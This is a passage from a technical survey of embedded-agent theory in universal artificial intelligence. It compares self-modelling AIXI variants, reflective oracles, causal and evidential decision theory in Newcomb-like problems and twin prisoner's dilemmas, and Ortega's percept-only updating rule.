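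Meulemans and colleagues define a family of agents in between. A k-step planner chooses its next k actions as a sequential planner would and uses its self-model to predict the rest. With k = 2, the plan covers both the jump and the swim, so the agent jumps. A longer crossing needs a larger k. Suppose the swim takes ten strokes, and the agent gives itself a 0.9 chance of making each stroke it hasn't planned. With k = 1, it plans only the jump, so its chance of arriving is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and it stays. With k = 5, it plans the jump and four strokes, which raises the chance to 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. It then jumps, but it no longer allows for a loss of control during those four strokes.

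They prove that, under additional assumptions, every k-step planner converges to a planner with an unlimited horizon. They explain that once the self-model has learned to predict k-step planning, planning k steps on top of it works like planning 2k steps, and the horizon keeps growing. The horizon can't grow this way if the agent avoids the situations in which it would see itself plan well.

### Whether the jump is evidence about the jumper

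The 0.3 in this example is the agent's chance of swimming given that it has jumped. In a larger self-model, that number depends on whether the agent updates ζ on the action it is considering.

Suppose the agent thinks it may be following one of two policies. The bold policy, with a weight of 0.3, jumps nine mornings in ten and then swims. The clumsy one, with a weight of 0.7, jumps one morning in ten and then sinks. If the agent keeps these weights while it considers the jump, its chance of swimming is 0.3 and it stays. If it treats the jump as evidence about its policy, the bold policy's weight becomes

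0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.34,

or about 0.79, and it jumps.

Catt and colleagues give a formula for Self-AIXI's action values that keeps the old weights. Wyeth and colleagues think this is probably a mistake, because it contradicts the rest of the paper. Taken literally, the formula would make Self-AIXI a kind of causal decision theorist that plans one step ahead. If the weights are updated instead, Self-AIXI is an evidential decision theorist, although its actions are evidence only about the agent itself, not about the world.

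### One mixture for the agent and its world

In July 2025 Wyeth proposed an agent whose actions can be evidence about both. Self-reflective AIXI has a single mixture ξ over whole histories, as joint AIXI does, but its hypotheses are programs with access to a reflective oracle. It plans one step ahead:

a_t = argmax_a E_ξ[γ_t r_t + γ_{t+1} r_{t+1} + … | h_<t a].

The formula takes the expected value of all future rewards, each multiplied by its discount factor γ, given the history and the action under consideration. The later actions, like the percepts, come from ξ.

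A program with access to the oracle can compute self-reflective AIXI's policy, so the agent is in its own hypothesis class, which may not be true of joint AIXI. If the environment is also in the class, the agent's predictions of both actions and percepts converge along the actual history.

With the oracle, a joint mixture also differs less from a pair of separate ones than one might expect. Let ψ be the mixture of environments and ζ the mixture of policies, both now made of programs with access to the oracle. Letting ψ and ζ interact produces a distribution over histories, written ψ^ζ. The oracle can compute it, so it is one of the hypotheses in ξ, and

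ξ ≥ c · ψ^ζ,

where c is its weight. In the other direction, the oracle can compute ξ's predictions for each percept, and these form an environment that belongs to ψ. It can also compute ξ's predictions for each action, and these form a policy that belongs to ζ. If the environment has weight w and the policy has weight ω, multiplying the two inequalities gives

ψ^ζ ≥ w · ω · ξ.

Each distribution is therefore at least a fixed fraction of the other. If w and ω are both 2⁻²⁰, an agent that predicts with ψ and ζ loses at most 40 bits more than one that predicts with ξ, over a history of any length. The argument requires the oracle because the proof splits ξ into its predictions for single actions and percepts. For the ordinary universal distribution, these predictions are harder to compute than the distribution itself, so they don't belong to the original classes.

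Wyeth concludes that the choice between one mixture and two is only an inductive bias. Self-AIXI can approximately learn that it is embedded in its world, and self-reflective AIXI can learn that it isn't. He uses the joint mixture because it is simpler.

The bias can still matter early on. Meulemans and colleagues compare bounds on the total prediction loss of the two kinds of agent. Suppose an agent plays against a copy of itself, its policy takes 100 bits to describe, and the rest of the world takes 50. A joint description can describe the policy once and use it for both players, so it needs about 150 bits. Separate descriptions of the agent and its environment need about 100 and 150 bits, since the second must contain the copy. The bound for separate mixtures is then higher by 100 bits. Meulemans and colleagues caution that these are only upper bounds and that the real losses may differ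 by much less.

### Losing control

Self-reflective AIXI predicts the actions its body carries out, so it can learn about action corruption without recomputing its past. It learns from its history that it usually presses button 0 in the room with radiation. It comes to value a visit at about 0.1 and stops going in, as the recomputing agent does.

Wyeth also proposes a version of the Heating Up game in which heat disrupts the agent's decisions instead of destroying the prizes. AIXI would never learn to expect its own mistakes, while self-reflective AIXI could.

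To make the claim more precise, Wyeth supposes that the hardware can corrupt the agent's actions in two ways. In some situations, the agent's choice has no effect on the action taken. In others, the hardware usually carries out the choice but has a small chance, the same for every choice, of switching to another action. Self-reflective AIXI does as well as it can in both cases. When its choice has no effect, every choice is equally good. When the hardware is noisy, the agent picks the best action, and its estimates account for later hardware errors.

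Random errors can even help an agent learn. If the hardware always has a fixed chance of carrying out each action, the agent eventually sees what follows each one, and its estimates converge to the true values under its corrupted policy. An agent that slipped off its island by accident would learn that it can swim, and would have less reason to stay next time.

The recomputing agent does better if the fault is systematic. Suppose the hardware always swaps actions 1 and 2, and only action 1 produces a reward. The recomputing agent learns that choosing 1 earns nothing, so it switches to choosing 2. Self-reflective AIXI observes only that it took action 2 and got no reward. It still values action 1 most highly, so it keeps choosing 1 and never gets a reward. Wyeth considers self-reflective AIXI's behavior fairly reasonable, because he thinks a decision theory should say which action an agent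 wants to carry out if it has control. An engineer whose hardware had this fault would find the recomputing agent more useful.

### The self-trust theorem

If an agent's hardware is reliable, it ought to end up acting like AIXI. Wyeth tried to prove that self-reflective AIXI does so as long as it trusts itself enough. Let μ be the true environment, which the theorem takes to be deterministic, and π the agent's own policy. The agent trusts itself to degree 1 − δ if

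ξ ≥ (1 − δ) μ^π,

which means that it gives a weight of at least 1 − δ to the hypothesis that the world is μ and that it will keep following π. According to the theorem, for any margin ε there is a δ small enough that such an agent's policy is within ε of optimal.

The result would have let one-step planners be as bold as AIXI without being as dogmatic. An agent that starts with high self-trust can still lose that trust if it sees its hardware fail, whereas AIXI can't represent that possibility.

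Wyeth has since marked the theorem as broken and doesn't think it is true as stated. The proof had to show that the agent never badly undervalues an action. It took the future the agent expects under its own policy and replaced each later choice with the best possible one, on the grounds that the agent picks the best action at every step. But the agent picks the action with the highest estimated value, and its estimates can be far too low for actions its policy never takes, so the replacement is invalid.

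The sink or swim game shows how it can fail. Suppose the agent gives weight 0.999 to the hypothesis that the game is as described and that it will follow its actual policy, and 0.001 to a hypothesis under which it jumps half the time and then swims with probability 0.3.

If the agent's actual policy is to stay, the first hypothesis gives jumping a probability of zero. When the agent considers jumping, it eliminates that hypothesis and puts all the weight on the second, so it values jumping at 0.3. It therefore stays, as the first hypothesis predicted, and gets 0.5 when it could have had 1. Replacing 0.001 with a smaller number does not change this result.

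If its actual policy is to jump, the first hypothesis survives, jumping is worth more than 0.999, and the agent jumps. Both outcomes are consistent, so the reflective oracle determines which one occurs, as it determined which side of the road the two drivers chose. This example is an inference from the definitions and doesn't appear in Wyeth's post, but it fits his suggestion that "cooperative" oracles, chosen to favour good outcomes, might repair the theorem.

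The reasoning behind the theorem works in a simpler case, where Self-AIXI knows its environment and its self-model matches its policy everywhere, including in situations it never reaches. In the water the best action is to swim, so the self-model predicts swimming, and the jump is worth 1. Working backwards in this way from the last decision to the first shows that the policy is optimal. The agent needs to know correctly what it would do in the water, and if it stays on the island, high confidence in its actual behaviour doesn't give it that knowledge.

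### Reading one's own source code

An agent might try to get this knowledge by reading its own program. Wyeth expects that the agent would then become certain of its future decisions. It would have to evaluate actions that it was certain not to take, but ordinary conditional probabilities are undefined for those actions.

The oracle version avoids dividing by zero because its mixture gives every finite history a positive probability. Meulemans and colleagues call this property a grain of uncertainty, and the class only has to include one universe in which all actions and percepts are random to satisfy it. But the oracle version may still reason like the agent that would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits.

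Suppose the agent has read its own code and is nearly certain that it will take action 1. Only two other hypotheses allow action 2. One is the random universe, with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and the other is that the agent's hardware is about to fail, with a weight of 2⁻⁶⁰. Both give action 2 a probability of 1/2. Because the second hypothesis has about a trillion times the weight of the first, the agent evaluates action 2 almost entirely by what would happen if its hardware were about to fail.

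Wyeth leaves open the question of what happens when learning drives the probabilities of some actions very close to zero, and notes that the problem isn't yet fully specified.

Self-AIXI avoids part of the difficulty because its environment mixture doesn't change when it considers an action. Whatever it has read about itself, it predicts the immediate result of action 2 as AIXI would, with the action on a tape, and uses its self-model only to predict its later actions. The two agents may therefore choose differently even though their mixtures agree up to a constant factor. A factor of 2⁴⁰ makes little difference to predictions over a long history, but it can determine the value of an action whose probability is only 2⁻⁶⁰.

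## 2015 to 2026: Whether an agent should treat its own action as evidence

AIXI can consider an action without changing its beliefs about the world, whereas Joint AIXI updates those beliefs because it treats the action as evidence about which world it is in. These approaches correspond to causal and evidential decision theory, respectively. Philosophers had compared the two theories mostly in problems with a single choice. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, extended both to an agent that alternates between taking actions and receiving percepts.

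### Hidden states

Their agent has a model μ of a world that includes the agent. The world has a hidden state s that the agent never sees directly, such as whether the agent carries a disease. The hidden state can affect both the percepts and the agent's own actions, so the model gives a probability for each action in each hidden state. An environment that reads actions from a tape gives no such probabilities.

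For a single choice, both theories predict the percept e after action a by averaging over the hidden states:

evidential: P(e | a) = Σ P(s | a) · P(e | s, a)

causal: P(e | do(a)) = Σ P(s) · P(e | s, a).

The evidential agent uses its action as evidence to update its beliefs about the hidden state, while the causal agent keeps the beliefs it already had. The notation do(a), from Judea Pearl's work on causality, marks the action as an outside intervention that carries no information about whatever would normally cause it.

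With several steps, the value of an action is the expected utility of the next percept plus the value of what follows. Everitt and colleagues define three theories that differ only in how they predict that percept. Here h is the history so far:

- The action-evidential agent uses μ(e_t | h, a_t), which updates on the action it is considering.
- The policy-evidential agent uses μ(e_t | h, a_t, π), which also updates on its plan π for all later steps, including what it would do in situations that may never arise.
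- The causal agent uses μ(e_t | h, do(a_t)), which updates on neither.

A causal agent that intervened on its whole plan would make the same predictions as the third, because later interventions provide no evidence about the next percept. The causal agent still learns from its past actions, and the only action it does not update on is the one it is choosing now.

### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

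Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, and the agent starts out thinking that the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty. For the evidential agent, taking one box raises the probability of the million to 0.99, and taking both lowers it to 0.01:

one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000

both boxes: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000.

For the causal agent, the probability stays at 0.5:

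one box: 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 500,000

both boxes: 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 1,001,000 = 501,000.

The causal agent takes both boxes whatever it believes about the contents, because the second box always adds exactly $1,000. The evidential agent takes one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

Because so little accuracy is enough, Everitt and colleagues think similar problems are fairly common. Employers try to predict whether applicants will be trustworthy, and someone with an AI's source code could predict its behaviour much more accurately than that. Everitt and colleagues also cite a 2009 survey of philosophers in which 31.4 per cent favoured taking both boxes and 21.3 per cent favoured taking one.

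### Contracts, looking and kittens

In one variation, the agent can first pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. The causal agent signs if it can do so before the prediction. The fine makes taking one box the better choice, the predictor foresees this, and the agent ends up with $700,000. Without the contract, it would have expected $501,000. The evidential agent refuses to sign because it would take one box anyway.

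In another variation, the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. Once it knows the contents, even an evidential agent takes both boxes, since its choice is no further evidence about them. The action-evidential agent foresees this and expects $501,000 if it looks and $990,000 if it doesn't, so it chooses not to look, even though looking is free. The causal agent takes both boxes either way and is indifferent to looking.

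Evidential reasoning does worse than causal reasoning in a problem about a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. Half the population has the parasite, which takes 10 points from its host. Petting a kitten is worth 1 point. Infected people pet kittens 80 per cent of the time and healthy people 20 per cent of the time. The evidential agent takes petting as a sign of infection, so it values petting at −7 and abstaining at −2, and it abstains. The causal agent values them at −4 and −5, so it pets the kitten. Petting doesn't cause the infection, so the evidential agent gives up a point without making itself any less likely to be infected.

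In a longer version of the problem, the two evidential theories lead to different choices. The agent can first give up 4 points to have a doctor remove the parasite. If it skips the doctor, it is certain to meet a kitten if healthy but has only a one in five chance of meeting one if infected. The action-evidential agent values skipping the doctor and leaving any kitten alone at −4.3, so it uses the doctor. The policy-evidential agent treats its plan to leave any kitten alone as evidence that it is healthy, so it values the same choices at −3.5 and skips the doctor.

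The second figure depends on an incidental detail of the formal model. Infected agents who meet no kitten must still take a second action, which has no effect, and the published arithmetic gives the planned action a probability of 1/2. Conditioning on the plan therefore halves the weight of that branch. Without this halving, the plan is worth about −5.1, and the policy-evidential agent would pay the doctor too.

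Everitt and colleagues think a decision theory should be judged by how much utility an agent gets by following it. They accept neither causal nor evidential decision theory as final, because by that standard the causal agent fails in Newcomb's problem and the evidential agents fail in the kitten problem.

The causal agent's choices also depend on how we write down the model. If we remove the hidden state from Newcomb's problem and say only that taking one box pays a million with probability 0.99, the observable probabilities and the evidential agent's choice stay the same. But the causal agent now takes one box, because it has no hidden state to hold fixed. Everitt and colleagues know of no general principle for deciding which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state.

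### AIXI and the two boxes

They also argue that a dualistic theory can't properly state Newcomb's problem, because it requires the probabilities of the percepts after each action, and the story doesn't make clear what these should be. But AIXI learns these probabilities from experience. The 2015 paper doesn't work out what AIXI would learn, so the calculations below are inferences from Hutter's definitions.

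The chronological condition forbids a percept from depending on a later action, but it doesn't restrict events the agent hasn't yet perceived. If AIXI sees the contents of the opaque box only after choosing, a hypothesis can read the choice from the tape and then output contents that match it with probability 0.99. This reverses the physical order of cause and effect, since the predictor filled the box before the choice, but it is a short and valid rule for predicting percepts.

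Suppose the only rival to this matching hypothesis is that a coin toss fills the box. If the matching hypothesis has weight w, taking one box instead of both gains 979,000 with weight w and loses 1,000 with weight 1 − w. AIXI therefore takes one box when w is above 1/980. Each time the contents match the choice, the odds of the matching hypothesis against its rival are multiplied by 0.99/0.5, or 1.98. Even if w starts at one in a million, eleven matches are enough to raise it above 1/980. AIXI then takes one box, as an evidential agent would, because it has learned what tends to follow each choice, without treating its action as evidence.

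If AIXI has always taken both boxes, a box that is always empty would also explain its experience. To find out whether the box is always empty, AIXI has to take only that box and risk losing $1,000. With many plays still to come, this may be worth the risk, since if the box turns out to be full, AIXI would gain nearly $1 million more on every later play.

In a single play, AIXI has no earlier results to learn from. Suppose it has learned physics from other experience, and its best hypothesis is that the contents are already settled whatever it writes on the tape. The matching hypothesis then needs extra bits to connect the contents to the tape. AIXI takes both boxes if this requires ten or more bits, which give the matching hypothesis a relative weight of at most 1/1,024, and takes one box if it requires nine or fewer.

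If the agent can see the contents of the boxes before it chooses, those contents are part of an earlier percept, so no hypothesis can make them depend on the later choice on the action tape. AIXI then takes both boxes, as the causal and evidential agents do after looking. In repeated play, it may still learn to take one box if the predictor relies on its past choices, because taking one box in this round then makes the predictor more likely to fill the box in the next, which is an ordinary causal effect.

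The tape can also lead AIXI into the evidential agent's mistake with the kitten. Suppose the parasite sometimes moves AIXI's hand, and AIXI records the movement as its own action. If AIXI has decided not to pet kittens, the parasite caused every petting in AIXI's history. AIXI therefore learns that illness always accompanies petting, which gives it another reason not to pet.

### A game against a copy

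A copy of the agent can take the predictor's place. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Let p be the probability that the copy's move matches the agent's, whichever move the agent makes. For an evidential agent, the values are

cooperate: 3p

defect: p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p.

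Cooperating is better when p is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. If the copy is certain to match, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 1.

An agent that holds the copy's move fixed assigns some probability q to the copy cooperating. Its expected payoff is 3q if it cooperates and 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q if it defects. Defecting is better by 1 + q, so the agent defects whatever it believes about the copy.

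Everitt and colleagues note that their causal graphs leave out the logical connection between two players that run the same program. For that reason, they don't regard either theory as a full account of an agent that is part of its world.

With an action tape and repeated play, AIXI could learn that its moves match its copy's, as it learned about the boxes. Two identical deterministic agents with the same history always make the same move, so a hypothesis that predicts the other player's move by copying the agent's own move from the tape is right in every round. That hypothesis is much shorter than a program that computes the copy's policy. But if both agents have always defected, the hypothesis that the other player always defects also fits the history. Neither agent may ever discover that if it had cooperated, the other would have cooperated too.

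### Embedded Bayesian agents

A single game against a copy gives the agent no such record, so any match has to come from its prior beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues developed a theory of agents with suitable priors, called embedded Bayesian agents. Like joint AIXI, these agents have a single mixture of hypotheses about whole universes, update it on both actions and percepts, and follow the action-evidential rule if they plan fully. Joint AIXI is outside its own hypothesis class, but embedded Bayesian agents can belong to theirs because their hypotheses may use a reflective oracle or the related reflective universal inductor.

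Suppose such an agent gives a weight of 0.8 to universes in which the other player is its twin. In half of these, by weight, both players cooperate, and in the other half both defect. The remaining 0.2 belongs to universes with unrelated players, in which all four outcomes are equally likely. When the agent considers cooperating, it eliminates every universe in which it defects. The probability that the other player cooperates becomes (0.4 + 0.05)/0.5 = 0.9. Cooperating is then worth 2.7 and defecting is worth 1.4. If the agent updated only on percepts, the probability would stay at 0.5, and it would value cooperating at 1.5 and defecting at 3.

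Meulemans and colleagues describe such agents as acting as if their actions decided which universe they live in. If every universe is deterministic, each action rules out the universes in which the agent does something else, and the agent chooses the action that leaves the most rewarding ones.

Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons to expect other agents to be similar. Agents may have a common origin, like AI systems built from the same base model or animals with shared genes, or they may have arrived separately at the same solution to a problem. Universes that contain similar agents also have shorter descriptions. They prove that with a prior based on program length, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. But this amount could be tiny, and the theorem doesn't show that it is ever enough to reach the 5/7 needed for cooperation.

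Michael Timothy Bennett has objected to this kind of reliance on description length because a program's length depends on the machine that interprets it. The objection matters more here than in Solomonoff's theory of prediction, where changing the machine changes the total loss by at most a constant. In a single game, that constant can determine whether the agent cooperates.

Meulemans and colleagues considered the causal alternative, in which beliefs about universes change only with percepts. They chose the evidential rule partly because it allows new kinds of cooperation, and partly because they thought it better matched today's AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow interventions. The second reason is about what engineers can build, and an evidential agent built that way could still make the mistake with the kitten.

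Meulemans and colleagues replace the Nash equilibrium with two new concepts. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best response to its beliefs about the universe, including its beliefs about how its behaviour is correlated with that of others. In an embedded equilibrium, the policies are optimal given the true similarities between the agents. They prove that embedded Bayesian agents whose beliefs contain a grain of truth come to play a subjective embedded equilibrium to within a small margin ε. Under further conditions, the agents approach an embedded equilibrium.

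These equilibria can include cooperation between twins in a single prisoner's dilemma, which no Nash equilibrium allows. But convergence to a subjective equilibrium doesn't seem to guarantee that twins will cooperate. Two copies might always defect because each believes the other would exploit it if it cooperated. The old problem of untaken actions remains, because neither copy would ever cooperate and see evidence against this belief.

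### Updating only on percepts

Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, starts with similar hypotheses but adopts the opposite rule. Each program p generates complete histories, including the agent's actions. After the agent takes action a_t and observes o_t, the weight of p becomes

w(p) · ν_p(o_t | h, a_t) / Σ_q w(q) · ν_q(o_t | h, a_t).

The formula omits the probability that the program gave to the action, so taking an action leaves every weight unchanged. The agent uses action probabilities only to decide what to do. It draws a program at random according to the current weights, then draws its next action from that program's probabilities. It doesn't maximise reward, which is one kind of observation.

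Ortega's rule goes further than the causal theory of 2015, which still lets an agent treat its past actions as evidence. After petting the kitten, the causal agent raises its probability of infection from 0.5 to 0.8 and would trade up to 8 points for a cure. Under Ortega's rule, the probability would stay at 0.5, and the agent would trade at most 5.

The rule in effect replaces the action tape with a restriction on how the agent updates. Wyeth and Hutter's second mixture, which discards the actions' probabilities, updates its weights in the same way, but its hypothesis class differs from Ortega's. Ortega admits only programs whose next-symbol probabilities can be approximated from below. This avoids hypotheses that become harder to compute when one separates their percepts from their actions. But it also excludes the universal distribution, so the proof that the second mixture dominates joint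 AIXI's distribution doesn't apply to Ortega's class.

The rule comes from work Ortega published with Daniel Braun in 2009 and 2010. Their Bayesian control rule already combined a mixture over complete histories with updates on observations alone. In such work, each hypothesis typically paired an environment with the best policy for it, so an agent that learned about its environment also learned how to act.

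### Mistaking a guess for knowledge

The rule prevents an error called self-delusion. Suppose two programs predict the same responses from the world, but one gives action 1 a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. An agent that starts with equal weights is equally likely to take either action. If it takes action 1 and counts this as evidence, the first program's weight rises to 0.9, and the probability of another action 1 rises to 0.82. After a second action 1, the weight is about 0.99. The agent is now nearly certain of the first program, although the world's responses don't favour either program. Under Ortega's rule, the weights stay equal because the agent doesn't count its own actions as evidence.

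The error is more harmful when the hypotheses come from watching experts. Suppose an agent has watched experts who know which of two doors hides a prize and open that door nine times in ten. The agent doesn't know where the prize is, but it imitates them by opening the left door. If it treats its own choice like an expert's, it becomes 90 per cent confident that the prize is on the left, when the true probability is 50 per cent. The experts' choices were good evidence because they knew where the prize was, but the agent was only guessing.

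### Learning to fill in the blanks

If an agent's own actions are never evidence, it can learn how to act only from what it observes. Ortega compares this to a list of questions and answers with the last answer missing. An agent that has learned to predict the earlier answers can produce the missing one by predicting it too.

This can fail if the agent can tell when it will have to answer. Two programs may then agree on every answer the world supplies but disagree on what to do when the agent is asked. Since the agent's own answers don't count as evidence, it can never find out which program is right.

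Ortega therefore adds a gate that decides by coin toss whether the world or the agent fills each blank. The agent can't tell in advance how the coin will land, so it must use the same method in both cases. It aims to give the answer the world would have written in its place.

Suppose the agent fills each blank with probability g, and the program that describes the world has a starting weight of w. If each question has one correct answer, the agent's expected number of wrong answers is at most

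g/(1 − g) · ln(1/w).

For a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and a fair coin, the limit is about 69 wrong answers over an unlimited lifetime. If the agent fills nine blanks in ten, the limit is about 624. When the right answer is random, a similar limit applies to how often the agent's probabilities can be far from the correct ones.

The proof starts from Solomonoff's inequality, which limits the agent's total loss on the blanks that the world fills. Because the coin doesn't depend on the answer, the expected loss on the agent's own blanks equals the expected loss on the world's blanks multiplied by the odds, g/(1 − g).

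If a teacher shows the answers to easy questions and leaves the hard ones blank, the coin is no longer independent of the answers and the bound doesn't apply. The bound also fails if the agent can recognise its own turns. As Ortega points out, the bound doesn't guarantee high reward or safety either. An agent that learned from harmful examples would imitate them just as accurately.

### When the link is real

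The danger of self-delusion is the strongest argument against evidential updating, but Meulemans and his coauthors' theory offers a partial answer. The agent at the two doors goes wrong because it takes itself for an expert. Suppose it also considers the true hypothesis, that it is guessing and finds the prize half the time. Each success multiplies the weight of the expert hypothesis, relative to the true one, by 0.9/0.5, and each failure by 0.1/0.5. A success and a failure together multiply it by 0.36, so the delusion soon disappears. Beliefs with a grain of truth give the agent this protection, but only for the actions it takes.

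The harm the delusion does also depends on how the agent uses its self-model. Ortega's agent draws its actions from the same mixture that predicts them, so learning from its own actions would turn an accidental choice into a habit. When an embedded agent plans fully, it ignores its predictions of its own actions in choosing. In the example where two programs agree about the world, this agent could become wrongly certain of one and still choose well.

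The strongest argument against Ortega's rule is that it discards information. Meulemans and colleagues argue that when agents are similar, one that learns from its own actions will on average predict the others more accurately. In a single game against a perfect copy, a reward-maximising agent that updated only on percepts would defect and receive 1 point, although cooperating would have earned it 3. A causal decision theorist can reply that the agent did as well as it could against the move its copy actually made. The two sides disagree about whether the agent may treat the copy's move as fixed while it is still choosing its own.

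In the kitten problem, the link between the agent's action and infection may not exist. Everitt and colleagues concede that their model doesn't describe the agent exactly, since it gives every action some probability while the agent's real policy is deterministic. An agent that leaves kittens alone because a formula tells it to would do so whether or not it was infected, so leaving them alone is no evidence that it is healthy. A more accurate self-model would reflect this, though the agent might still misjudge petting, which it never tries. When the agent plays against a copy of itself, a more accurate self-model doesn't remove the link between their actions, because whatever the agent learns about its own program is also true of its twin's.
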